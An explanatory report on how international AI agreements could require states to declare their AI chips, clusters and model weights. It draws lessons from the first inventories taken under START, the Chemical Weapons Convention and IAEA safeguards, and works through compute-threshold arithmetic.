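# Baseline declarations of AI chips, clusters and model weights in international agreements

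## What a baseline declaration is and why an AI agreement would need one

A baseline declaration is a state's first formal statement, under an international agreement, of the controlled items it holds on a given date. States have exchanged such statements for decades under nuclear and chemical arms treaties. No international agreement limits AI development yet, so an AI baseline exists only in proposals. People want one because of the problem that would arise if two states agreed not to train any AI model with more than a fixed amount of computing. Each has spent years buying or making specialised chips, partly through private companies and partly in secret, and neither knows how many the other holds. A year later, one reports that it has kept to the cap. The other can see some of its rival's data centers by satellite, but cannot tell whether these are nearly all of them or only half.

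Public estimates identify who owns most frontier AI chips, but not where most of them are. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how states could enforce AI agreements, cites figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. It attributed 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China, and the rest belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch's catalogue of data centers, compiled from permits, company documents and satellite images, covers facilities that house about 15% of the chips. Epoch only looked for large data centers, so a more thorough search would find more.

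### Chips, clusters and weights

An AI baseline would list AI chips, clusters and model weights. An AI chip is a processor built mainly to train or run AI models, such as Nvidia's data-center GPUs or Google's TPUs. A model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights. During training, chips pass text or other data through the model, measure how far the output misses the target, and adjust the weights slightly, repeating this a huge number of times. Running the finished model for users, called inference, takes the same kind of arithmetic on the same chips.

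The unit of that arithmetic is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, and a training run's size is the total FLOP it uses. Chips differ greatly in speed, so the number of chips is a poor measure of computing capacity. Researchers instead convert holdings into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip, about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second.

A worked example gives a feel for the scale. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), suggest prohibiting any training run above $10^{24}$ FLOP. Suppose an H100 sustains half its peak speed, the fraction that the draft's own cost estimates assume. One chip would then need

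$$\frac{10^{24}}{0.5 \times 9.9 \times 10^{14}} \approx 2 \times 10^{9} \text{ seconds},$$

or about 64 years, to reach the limit. Ten thousand chips that divide the work evenly would get there in a little over two days.

Developers train large models on many chips at once, so a baseline would also list clusters. A cluster is a set of AI chips that share a building or a network so that they can work on one task. A chip count doesn't show how many clusters a state has, because an owner can split one large cluster among several warehouses, or join several small ones, without buying or selling chips.

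The third object is model weights, the numbers set by training that determine how a model behaves. Today's large models have hundreds of billions to trillions of them, according to Scher and colleagues. Anyone with the weights file and enough chips can run the model without repeating the training. They can also train it further, which takes much less computing than starting again, so the MIRI draft sets a separate, lower limit of $10^{23}$ FLOP for training on top of an existing model.

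Chips, clusters and weights differ greatly in how easily they can be counted. Chips are the easiest, because they are physical objects that last for years and very few firms can make advanced ones. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three companies produce the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them, and the Dutch firm ASML alone builds the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. A declaration can therefore be compared with production records. Large clusters can be detected by their electricity use and cooling. Ten thousand H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts continuously and need a cooling plant that looks odd on a building of that size, whereas a hundred fit inside a 12-meter container with nothing distinctive on the outside. Weights leave no such physical trace, since a trillion of them at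 two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary store-bought drive, and a copy costs almost nothing.

### Correctness and completeness

A declaration can be correct without being complete. Suppose a traveller declares two bottles of whisky on a customs form, and the officer finds both in the suitcase. The form is correct because everything it lists is there. If the traveller has a third bottle in a coat pocket, the form is still correct but incomplete. The officer can check correctness by looking for the listed bottles in the suitcase. To check completeness, she would have to search the coat, the hand luggage and perhaps the traveller's companion, and even if she found nothing, she couldn't be certain that there were no other bottles.

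Inspectors at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) distinguish between the correctness of a state's declaration, meaning whether what it lists is accurate, and its completeness, meaning whether it leaves anything out. The same two problems apply to AI. If a state declares 40,000 chips at a named site, inspectors can go there and count them. If it declares 2 million chips in total, visits to declared sites won't show whether it has another 300,000 elsewhere.

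Koopmanschap and Barten build their analysis around this difference, though in other terms. In their scheme most existing chips come under control through declarations that each state makes on joining, and a separate effort then hunts for whatever the declarations left out. They expect the hunt to fail before anything else does. Facilities of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more are mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide them, and detection gets much harder below that. Against an owner who does try, they could not rule out hidden facilities of between 10,000 and 100,000. (They are open about how thin the evidence is: the 10,000 figure rests on a single open-source analysis, and intelligence agencies may well do better.)

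By the arithmetic above, a hidden cluster at the very bottom of that range could pass the MIRI draft's limit in about three days. The same cluster would need more than six years to reach $10^{27}$ FLOP, the limit in two of the other proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison. How complete a baseline has to be therefore depends heavily on the cap it supports, since a gap that hardly matters under a loose cap can defeat a strict one. As training methods improve, a dangerous model takes less computing, so the cap has to come down and omissions that negotiators could once tolerate start to matter.

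### What negotiators would use it for

The simplest use of a baseline declaration is to measure change. Suppose a state declares 2 million H100-equivalents, and its records for the following year show 300,000 arriving and 50,000 being scrapped. Inspectors should then find 2.25 million. If they find 2.4 million, someone has to explain the extra 150,000, which either came in through an unmonitored channel or were missing from the original declaration. Without the baseline, inspectors could not tell from a count of 2.4 million that anything was unexplained.

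The opening count is especially important because the parties might not search for hidden chips again. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if the parties track every new chip from the factory to a monitored building, they need to search for hidden capacity only when a state joins, since no new chips can reach the hidden sites afterwards. Any chips missed in the first inventory would then remain uncounted until they wore out or someone found them by chance.

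A baseline also settles which existing things the parties will grandfather, meaning keep lawful under a rule that would forbid new ones. The MIRI draft would prohibit new training runs above its limit but let people keep using current AI technology, and developers have already trained a number of models above that limit. A legal model from the month before the agreement may be indistinguishable in size and ability from an illegal one from the month after, so the parties need a dated list to tell them apart. The list has to guard against false additions as well as omissions, because a party might hide chips, but a developer with a new, forbidden model would want to pass it off as an old one.

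A baseline declaration also gives inspectors a claim they can test. A small team can settle in a visit whether a building holds the 40,000 chips a state says it does. Estimating how many chips the whole country has is a job for an intelligence agency, and the estimate will have wide error bars and rely on sources that nobody can show to the other side. Once a state has declared its data centers, a satellite photograph of an unlisted one shows not only that the site exists but also that the state made a false statement, which it has to answer for.

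A declaration with no other checks behind it would not expose a state that leaves off the chips it means to cheat with. Koopmanschap and Barten similarly argue that if nobody can find the hidden facilities, the regime monitors only what its members choose to show. The MIRI draft combines mandatory reporting with many other measures, including supply-chain tracking, power monitoring, whistleblowers, intelligence work and challenge inspections, which are visits that one party demands at a place it suspects. The declaration commits a cheating state to a fixed account, which it must keep consistent with factory records, electricity bills and the memories of everyone who installed the machines. That makes cheating harder, though nobody has yet managed to say how much harder for AI chips.

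### Who has proposed an inventory

The idea developed over a few years of papers, most of which treat the first inventory as one component among many. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker reviewed the record of nuclear verification to see what would apply to AI development that depends on thousands of specialised chips. Akash Wasil and colleagues published *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* in 2024, and Ben Harack and colleagues at the University of Oxford's Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published *Verification for International AI Governance* in 2025.

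The MIRI draft of November 2025 comes closest to treaty language. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would locate existing chips, track new ones and monitor how their owners use them. No more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth in 2025) could be kept together outside a monitored facility. According to the draft, the plan would be technically sufficient if states adopted it now, but the political will to do so does not exist.

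*How to Catch a GPU*, published by Koopmanschap and Barten in July 2026, compares eight such proposals measure by measure. Seven include a registry of chip locations, among them those by Wasil, the Oxford group and MIRI. The eighth, by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, relies on tracking production instead. This is about as close to consensus as this literature gets, but the seven agree on having a registry, which leaves largely open how to compile its first entries. Koopmanschap and Barten classify the registry as a measure for newly made chips and only briefly mention declaring existing ones before turning to detection. They also leave out how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, which may matter most to those two governments.

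### Where the United States and China stand

By early December 2026, neither the US nor the Chinese government had described any channel between them that covers chip counts or inventories. Their existing arrangements date from President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which describe in nearly the same terms a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The American statement calls the subject "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. US officials said in September that export controls were outside the AI talks. Trump also objected to sharing in general, and a baseline declaration would be a fairly clear case of it. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes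 him telling reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

Before the two presidents met again, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the dialogue to include exchanges of good practice on testing advanced models before release and a direct line for alerts about serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Both measures concern how models behave, and neither requires a state to reveal how much hardware it has.

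The Shenzhen meeting produced little in writing. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that Beijing's account called for coordination on AI safety and for keeping the technology under human control, but did not mention American chip restrictions. It also reported that the two sides agreed only "in principle to explore" the incident mechanism, which sounds weaker than September's agreement to establish one. The mechanism's scope is still unclear. On his return, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that there were no details of what these would be, when negotiations would start or how the rules would apply.

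The most definite result of the talks was an understanding that humans must take part in any major military decision that involves AI. Bessent disclosed it in a television interview, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. An itemised list of chips, open to the other side's inspectors, would go much further than this understanding.

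The two governments do discuss chips, but only as a dispute. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department announced rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centers in third countries, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. Export licences give Washington a partial record of the chips China buys, but probably cover a shrinking share of the chips it has. The best chip that Chinese buyers can get under licence is Nvidia's H200. According to Bessent in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, it has drawn few orders, as Chinese firms try to build their own. American licences don't record chips that Chinese factories make for Chinese customers, so a full count of those would have to start with Beijing's own figures.

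## How the START treaties, the Chemical Weapons Convention and IAEA safeguards took their first inventories

Governments have handed this kind of information to rivals before. The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged lists of their long-range nuclear forces for START I, the arms reduction treaty they signed in July 1991. States that join the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) declare their stocks of poison gas and the plants that made it, and nearly every country without nuclear weapons reports its uranium and plutonium to the IAEA. The procedures differ considerably, mostly because the items do. START I covered a few thousand missiles and bombers under military command, the CWC covered millions of shells awaiting destruction, and IAEA safeguards cover civilian fuel that power companies still use.

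### START I: a list made before signature

START I limited each side to 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads (US State Department, *START Treaty*). The baseline was a memorandum of understanding on data within the treaty, in which each side gave its figures as of 1 September 1990, eleven months before signing. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Memorandum of Understanding*, in late 1990 negotiators chose that date so that each side could study the other's figures before signing. Because the date had already passed, neither side could move equipment in anticipation of it, as the Soviet Union had done before the treaty on conventional forces in Europe.

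The memorandum lists launchers, missiles, bombers, support vehicles and related buildings, base by base. The Americans entered about 2,250 deployed missiles and bombers, and the Soviets about 2,500. Where a side had nothing to enter, it had to show why. "NONE" meant that it had no such item, a dash meant that the category did not apply to it, and a blank meant that the data did not exist yet but would follow. Because of these rules, a side that left something out could not easily claim later that it had just not filled in the box yet.

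According to the Federation of American Scientists analysis, either party could later question any entry in the document that wasn't specifically marked as agreed. The main exception was the number of warheads per missile. The parties agreed on a number for each type of missile and multiplied, rather than opening every missile to count. Each of the first 150 American bombers equipped with long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads, although the treaty let it carry up to 20. Each of the first 180 Soviet bombers equipped with such missiles counted as eight, although it could carry up to 16.

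A baseline can also reveal that a party already exceeds a limit. The Soviet Union declared 37 fixed test launchers, but the treaty would allow only 25, so it had to destroy 12 before the treaty entered into force. The Soviet declaration also included 12 launchers on a single submarine, even though the Soviets had eliminated them before signature, because they still existed on the reference date of 1 September 1990.

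Under the US State Department's *START Treaty Annex J to the MOU*, the parties also had to give each location's coordinates to the nearest minute of latitude and longitude (a minute of latitude is a bit under two kilometers), and to the nearest second where two similar-looking sites stood close together. Within 30 days of signature, each side handed over a scale diagram of every site that inspectors could visit. A diagram had to show the boundary, the road and rail entrances, and every structure big enough to hold a declared item, unless its doorway was too small to let one in. Photographs had to be taken on black and white film, with a striped measuring gauge beside the object. Either side could publish the 1990 figures, but not the other's coordinates or diagrams.

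The negotiators deliberately left some places outside the system. A submarine in overhaul was listed at its home base so that inspectors had no reason to enter the shipyard, where neither navy could easily have hidden sensitive equipment from them. They accepted this because satellites could generally track submarines.

### START I: the second count and the first inspections

START I entered into force in December 1994, more than four years after the 1990 reference date. By then the Soviet Union no longer existed, and parts of its arsenal lay in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. The drafters had expected a delay, though not one of this kind. Under the US State Department's *START Treaty Notification Protocol*, each party had 30 days from entry into force to supply new figures in every category, current as of that date. Inspectors checked these figures rather than the 1990 ones, which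 had been used in the negotiations.

To keep the register current, each party sent a full new set of data every six months and, between these updates, reported individual changes within five days. Mobile missiles are the easiest to lose track of, so they were tracked more closely. Each had a unique identifier, and the parties exchanged all the identifiers within the first 30 days. When a party moved a mobile missile that was not on a launcher from one facility to another, it had 48 hours after the missile arrived to report the identifier, both facilities, and the dates of departure and arrival.

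Before they counted anything, inspectors had to know what they were looking at. Each side therefore put on exhibitions, where the other side's inspectors measured an example of each missile and checked how to tell one kind of bomber from another. Then came a baseline period of 120 days, from day 45 to day 165 after entry into force. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* describes how a visit worked:

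1. The inspecting side gave notice that a team was coming, but not where it would go. The team named the site after it landed.
2. An hour after the time for naming the site, a freeze began there. At missile bases, nothing big enough to be or to contain a declared item could leave.
3. On arrival the team, usually of up to ten people, received a safety briefing and a site diagram brought up to date. This could take no more than an hour.
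4. The inspectors counted what was there and searched any space at least 97% as long, wide and high as the item they were looking for. They could post people at the exits.
5. Most later inspections had to end within 24 hours, or 32 by agreement. A baseline inspection could go on until the team had finished.

Each side could run up to ten baseline and new-facility inspections at once. After day 165, yearly quotas limited most kinds of surprise visit. Each side could make 15 visits a year to check updated figures or suspect sites, ten to count the warheads on missiles, and three to facilities the other side had closed. So the parties put most of their effort into the opening count and later relied on a small number of surprise visits to check the updates.

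Inspectors had very little power to look anywhere else. The treaty allowed suspect-site inspections only at places on an agreed list, which had three sites for each side according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*, and only to check that nobody was secretly assembling mobile missiles there. Elsewhere, each side relied on national technical means, meaning its own satellites and other remote monitoring, which the other promised not to obstruct. The two sides also stationed monitors at the gates of plants that assembled mobile missiles, to count what came out. A hidden missile force would have needed silos, submarines, or large vehicles and bases for them, and it's hard to build many of those without being photographed.

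The US military had to adjust to opening its sites, even to its own services. As the baseline period approached, Brigadier General Gregory Govan of the US On-Site Inspection Agency said that visits to a submarine facility by the American army and air force had been "anathema" until mock inspections began a couple of years earlier. The same facilities were now due to receive Russians, Ukrainians, Belarusians and Kazakhs.

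### New START, and what has replaced it

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, could reuse much of the work done under START I. It had no separate baseline inspections because, as the Union of Concerned Scientists points out, the United States already had baseline data on Russian facilities from the 1994 to 2009 inspections. The two governments exchanged facility lists and site diagrams a month after signing, and full data within 45 days of entry into force. Inspections could begin 60 days after entry into force, according to Defence IQ's *arms control and international security new start*.

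New START extended unique identifiers from mobile missiles to every treaty-limited missile and heavy bomber. It allowed 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons (Type One) and eight at places such as storage and repair sites (Type Two). Identifiers help inspectors learn more from so few visits. Suppose a country declares 50 missiles at each of two bases but owns only 50, or wants to hide that some have gone elsewhere. If it had declared only totals, it could try to show inspectors the same missiles at both bases. If every missile has its own number, inspectors will notice when one that belongs at the first base turns up at the second with no report of a move.

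New START inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and President Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023. The treaty and its limit of 1,550 deployed warheads on each side ended on 5 February 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reported the next day that both governments wanted new talks soon. Putin had offered to respect the old limits for another year if Washington did the same, but President Trump ignored the offer and wanted a treaty that included China, which Beijing refused.

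No treaty has replaced New START. When Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date for it and announced no arms control talks (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026)). A successor treaty would probably need its own baseline inspections. The drafters of New START relied on old data, but neither side can do that now, because a register loses its value fairly quickly once people stop checking it and there have been no inspection visits for more than six years.

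### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since April 1997, bans chemical weapons outright, so its baseline is a list of things to destroy. Each state sends its declaration to an international body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), within 30 days of the convention taking effect for that state. Article III lists what the declaration must contain, and an annex on verification gives the details.

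Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state with chemical weapons declares the total quantity of each chemical and the name and coordinates of every storage site. It adds a map of each site showing the bunkers, and an inventory of what they hold. The inventory identifies each chemical by name and structural formula and gives the type, number and filling of the munitions, including empty ones. The state must also list any weapons on its territory that belong to someone else and give a general plan for destroying its own.

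A state must also declare every plant it has used to make chemical weapons since 1 January 1946, even if the plant has closed, and any weapons or production equipment it has sent abroad or received since then. For each plant, the state gives the location, construction dates, products and annual capacity. This history helps to test whether the stockpile figure is complete. If a plant could make 1,000 tonnes a year and ran for ten years, the state would need to explain a declared stock of only 500 tonnes.

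The Chemical Weapons Convention lets states leave out of their declarations any chemical weapons that they buried on their own land before 1 January 1977, as long as these stay buried, and any that they dumped at sea before 1 January 1985. Armies got rid of a great deal of gas in these ways after the world wars and kept poor records of it. If states had been required to declare it all, many would have been in breach from the first day. Recovering the weapons is also often more dangerous than leaving them in place.

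A state must open its storage sites and production plants to OPCW inspectors immediately after declaring them. At a storage site, the inspectors confirm the type and quantity of chemicals, count the munitions by type, and attach seals that would reveal any later removal. From then on, the state may move the weapons only to a destruction facility. This makes the register much simpler, because almost every later entry records either a transfer to destruction or the destruction itself.

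Eight states have declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agent, in roughly 8.7 million munitions and containers. Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes and the United States nearly 28,000. Fourteen states, including China, declared 97 production facilities. The OPCW confirmed in July 2023 that the last of the declared stockpile had been destroyed. These totals include states that joined the convention late, and they cover only what governments declared. Syria's declaration, for example, turned out to have serious gaps.

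Civilian industry makes some of the same chemicals, so governments also have to collect reports from private firms. For most of the chemicals on the convention's second list, a plant has to report if it makes, processes or uses more than one tonne a year. For the third list, which contains chemicals with large commercial uses, the threshold is 30 tonnes. Initial industry declarations are due in the same 30 days, which proved too short. The United States declared its military stockpile on time, but Congress had not yet passed a law requiring companies to report, and the industry declarations arrived in 2000, about three years late.

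On paper, the CWC provides the strongest power to inspect undeclared sites. Any party can request a challenge inspection at any place in another party's territory, declared or not. The inspected party can't refuse the team entry to the country, but it can take up to 108 hours after the team lands to let it inside the perimeter, and it can limit what the inspectors see to protect unrelated secrets. No state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. Governments seem to have worried about publicly accusing another state and finding nothing, or about prompting a request in return.

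### IAEA safeguards

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material, through agreements based on a model from the early 1970s called INFCIRC/153. The recognised nuclear-weapon states, including the United States and China, choose which of their facilities to place under safeguards, so neither of the two countries that matter most for AI has given the IAEA a full national inventory. China has also never joined a treaty like START.

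Under INFCIRC/153, the reference date is the last day of the month in which the agreement enters into force, and the state must send its initial report within 30 days of that date. If an agreement takes effect on 10 March, the report must list the material held on 31 March and be sent to the IAEA by 30 April. It covers all nuclear material subject to safeguards, regardless of owner or origin. Uranium ore is excluded because the full accounting rules apply only once the material is pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched. The state separately describes the design of each nuclear facility, including its layout, its capacity and how the operator accounts for nuclear material.

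The report is divided into material balance areas. Each is a place, often a plant or part of one, where the operator can measure everything that goes in or out and take stock of what is inside. The division helps inspectors locate a problem. A 10-kilogram shortfall in a country's total could have come from anywhere in the country, but if one fuel plant is 10 kilograms short and every other area balances, inspectors know to investigate that plant.

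The IAEA uses the initial report to compile a national inventory and sends inspectors to verify it. These first inspections are called ad hoc because they take place before the IAEA and the state have settled the detailed arrangements for each facility. Inspectors may go to any location where the initial report, or their own follow-up work, indicates that nuclear material is present. They compare the operator's records with the report, count and weigh items, measure radiation and take samples. Once the detailed arrangements are in place, inspectors move to routine inspections, which are normally limited to agreed "strategic points" in each facility.

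IAEA inspectors base the thoroughness of their checks on the significant quantity, the approximate amount of nuclear material that could be enough to make a bomb. It is 8 kilograms for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Inspectors need a good chance of noticing if that much has disappeared, and can be less strict about a few grams.

A state can ask the IAEA to exempt small amounts, but there is a ceiling for the whole country. For plutonium and enriched uranium together it is one kilogram, with uranium weighted by how enriched it is. A mass $m$ of uranium in which a fraction $e$ is uranium-235 counts as

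$$
c = \begin{cases} m\,e & \text{if } e \geq 0.2 \\ 5\,m\,e^2 & \text{if } e < 0.2. \end{cases}
$$

Twenty kilograms of power-reactor fuel at 5% enrichment uses up a quarter of the allowance. Below 20%, doubling the enrichment quadruples the amount counted against the allowance. The allowance applies to the whole country, so a state cannot assemble a bomb's worth of material out of many small exemptions. States with very little material can also sign a protocol that suspends most of the procedure. The original protocol excused them even from the initial report, but the IAEA's governing board tightened it in 2005.

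### Why the IAEA looked mainly at declared material

INFCIRC/153 gives the IAEA the right and the duty to apply safeguards to all of a state's peaceful nuclear material, including any the state has not declared. But almost all of the inspectors' practical rights of access applied to places the state had already listed. The IAEA could ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but it needed the state's agreement, and a request was in effect an accusation that the state was hiding something.

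This was largely deliberate. West Germany, Japan and other countries with growing nuclear industries were giving up nuclear weapons while the nuclear powers kept theirs, and they did not want inspectors moving freely through their plants when American and Soviet competitors faced no such inspections. The Non-Proliferation Treaty refers to safeguarding the flow of material at "certain strategic points". Many also assumed that a complete secret fuel cycle would be too big and expensive to hide from intelligence agencies, so they thought material was more likely to be diverted from a declared plant. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that throughout the nuclear negotiations, states wanted effective checks but also wanted to protect commercial secrets, limit disruption and keep their industries competitive.

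The assumption failed in Iraq, which came close to a weapon while under inspection, and in 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol. States that adopt it make a much wider declaration within 180 days of its entry into force. They describe their uranium mines, every building on their nuclear sites, their factories for items such as centrifuge parts, and their research on the fuel cycle, even where it uses no nuclear material. They also report exports of specialised equipment every quarter. For some research that the government neither funds nor controls, the state only has to make "every reasonable effort" to find out about it.

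Inspectors check this wider declaration selectively, because the protocol rules out doing so "mechanistically or systematically". They can visit specific places, usually at 24 hours' notice, to resolve doubts or look for signs of undeclared activity. If they are already at a site, they may need to give only two hours' notice to enter another building there. They can also take swabs at locations that the state has not declared. The IAEA doesn't need to suspect a violation before it uses these powers, so a visit seems much less accusatory than a special inspection.

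### What carries over to chips

The table compares the five procedures.

| | What the state declares | Deadline | Detail | First check | Power to look elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| START I | Long-range missiles, launchers and bombers | Before signature, then within 30 days of entry into force | Number and type at each base, coordinates, site diagrams | The other side's inspectors, days 45 to 165 | A few listed sites; otherwise satellites |
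| New START | The same | 45 days | As above, plus an identifier for each missile and bomber | No baseline inspections; ordinary ones from day 60 | Satellites |
| CWC | Chemical weapons, production plants and some civilian chemicals | 30 days | Chemical, quantity, munition type, site map; plants since 1946 | OPCW inspectors, immediately after the weapons declaration | Challenge inspection anywhere |
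| INFCIRC/153 | Nuclear material in peaceful use | 30 days from the end of the month of entry into force | Amount and composition in each material balance area | IAEA ad hoc inspections | Special inspection, with the state's agreement |
| Additional Protocol | Nuclear sites, research, mines, manufacturing and trade | 180 days | Descriptions, maps, scale of activity | Selective visits, no full check | Short-notice access, including swabs at undeclared places |

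START's method of counting twice would suit an AI agreement well. The parties would want to see figures for chip holdings before they signed, but holdings change so fast that those figures would be badly out of date by the time the agreement took effect. Identifiers would work too, since manufacturers already give chips serial numbers. The rules on size would not help, because chips fit through any door. Inspectors looking for a missile could ignore any building with a narrow one. For clusters in operation, inspectors might be able to rule out buildings by their power supply instead, because a building without several megawatts can't run 10,000 chips, though it could still store them.

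The number of AI chips may be less of an obstacle than it looks. There are about 20 million frontier AI chips, several thousand times the number of missiles and bombers in START I, but CWC inspectors handled millions of munitions. They could do so partly because the American and Russian stocks were at only 16 sites in total, where inspectors could seal the bunkers and check samples. Large AI data centers are similarly concentrated, but millions of chips are in smaller facilities, which makes them harder to inventory. Nobody will agree to keep working chips under seal, as munitions were while they awaited destruction. Operators also regularly replace broken chips and move others between buildings, so an AI register would need far more updates than a chemical one.

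A bigger difference from START is that private companies own many AI chips. An army can order its bases to report, but a government needs a law to make companies report. The three-year delay in the American chemical declarations shows how long that can take, even when the government supports the convention. A 30-day deadline for chips would be realistic only if the domestic reporting law were already in force.

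IAEA safeguards are the nearest match overall. They cover valuable civilian items that companies keep using, and the state collects the companies' reports and answers for them. Weighting uranium by enrichment resembles converting different chips into H100-equivalents. But chips have no natural equivalent of the significant quantity, which for plutonium is eight kilograms no matter how long a violator waits. The number of chips needed to reach a training limit depends on how long their owner is prepared to run them. At half their peak speed, about 23,000 H100s would reach the MIRI draft's limit in a day, 780 in a month and 64 in a year.

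Chips are also harder to detect from outside. Uranium and plutonium leave traces that a swab can pick up long after the material is gone, which is a large part of why the Additional Protocol's access is useful. A room that used to hold a cluster has heavy wiring and perhaps a cooling plant, and a new tenant can have an ordinary explanation for both.

Baker draws a fairly optimistic conclusion from the nuclear record. As he sees it, both nuclear and AI inspectors have to verify a nationwide inventory of items with civilian uses, against capable opponents, without exposing secrets. States have accepted comparable intrusions before; the two superpowers told each other where their nuclear bases were. By his rough calculation, direct inspection costs for large-scale AI training in data centers would be similar to or lower than those for nuclear safeguards. His conclusion depends on engineers first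 developing ways to check chips without exposing the owner's data or models. He concentrates on checks built into the chips, which still need research.

He also finds that the strongest version of each nuclear system has had no known major failure. This is somewhat weaker evidence than it sounds, because a successful violation would remain unknown, and the systems faced only a few known attempts at serious cheating. The failures of the older IAEA system are more informative. It concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. An AI baseline that relied only on visits to declared data centers would have the same weakness.

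Baker's main advice is to begin with a limited system and expand it, as every strong nuclear system grew out of a weaker one. The Americans and Soviets, for example, inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before they opened up their long-range ones. The drawback for a chip baseline is that any chips that go missing while the system is weak will still be missing when it becomes strong. But AI chips wear out or fall behind within years, while plutonium lasts for thousands. If the parties tracked all new production from the start, gaps in the first inventory would slowly matter less, provided that the hidden chips were too few to do much harm in the meantime.

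## Deciding what must be declared and as of which date

A state can be accused of omitting chips only if the agreement required it to list them, so drafters have to settle which chips count, how small a holding must be to go unlisted, what unit to count in, which state lists each chip, and the date on which the list must be accurate. The MIRI draft contains treaty language that settles most of these questions but leaves the date open.

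### Which chips count

The draft's definition of an AI chip can include hardware built for other purposes if people can effectively repurpose it for AI. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, and they mostly avoid drawing one. A holding is covered if its chips could train or run AI models and their combined speed is high enough, which includes every supercomputer, even one used only to forecast the weather.

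The alternative is to identify certain chips as AI chips and exclude the rest, as American export controls do. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect an agreement to work roughly this way. A company lawyer can apply such a list in an afternoon, but it goes out of date quickly, and manufacturers can design chips to fall just outside it, as Nvidia did with its A800 and H800 after the American controls of 2022.

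It is hard to decide whether consumer graphics cards should be declared. Koopmanschap and Barten leave them out of their analysis, though they expect better hardware and new training methods to make such cards more useful for large training runs. The MIRI draft counts them once there are enough in one place. If a gaming card had a third of an H100's performance, 49 of them in one room would exceed the draft's threshold. A household with two cards would be far below it, but an animation studio might have to declare its cards.

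### The smallest holding that counts

The draft requires the declaration of every "covered chip cluster", which it defines as any set of AI chips with a combined capacity above 16 H100-equivalents. Chips belong to the same set if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if someone has networked them to work on one job. Chips in the same place therefore count even if they are switched off. Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building form a covered cluster, but two do not, because their combined capacity is exactly 16 H100-equivalents.

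Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly by working out how long such a small set would take to do something forbidden. Besides banning runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP, their draft requires inspectors' approval for any run above $10^{22}$. They assume 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs about twice as fast as 16-bit, and half of peak speed. The draft counts an 8-bit operation as a full operation, so a developer who switches from 16 bits to 8 reaches the limits in half the time. Sixteen chips then perform

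$$16 \times 0.5 \times 1.98 \times 10^{15} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{16} \text{ FLOP per second}$$

and reach $10^{22}$ FLOP in about 7.3 days. Reaching $10^{24}$ takes a hundred times as long, or two years. The owner of an unlisted set could therefore slip past the approval requirement in a week, but would find a banned run impractical.

The same calculation for larger holdings gives the times below. The last column uses $10^{27}$ FLOP, the limit in two other proposals.

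| H100s | Time to $10^{22}$ FLOP | Time to $10^{24}$ FLOP | Time to $10^{27}$ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | 2,000 years |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | 320 years |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 | 1.7 minutes | 2.8 hours | 117 days |

These times assume that the work divides perfectly and nothing breaks down, so real runs would take longer, especially on the largest clusters.

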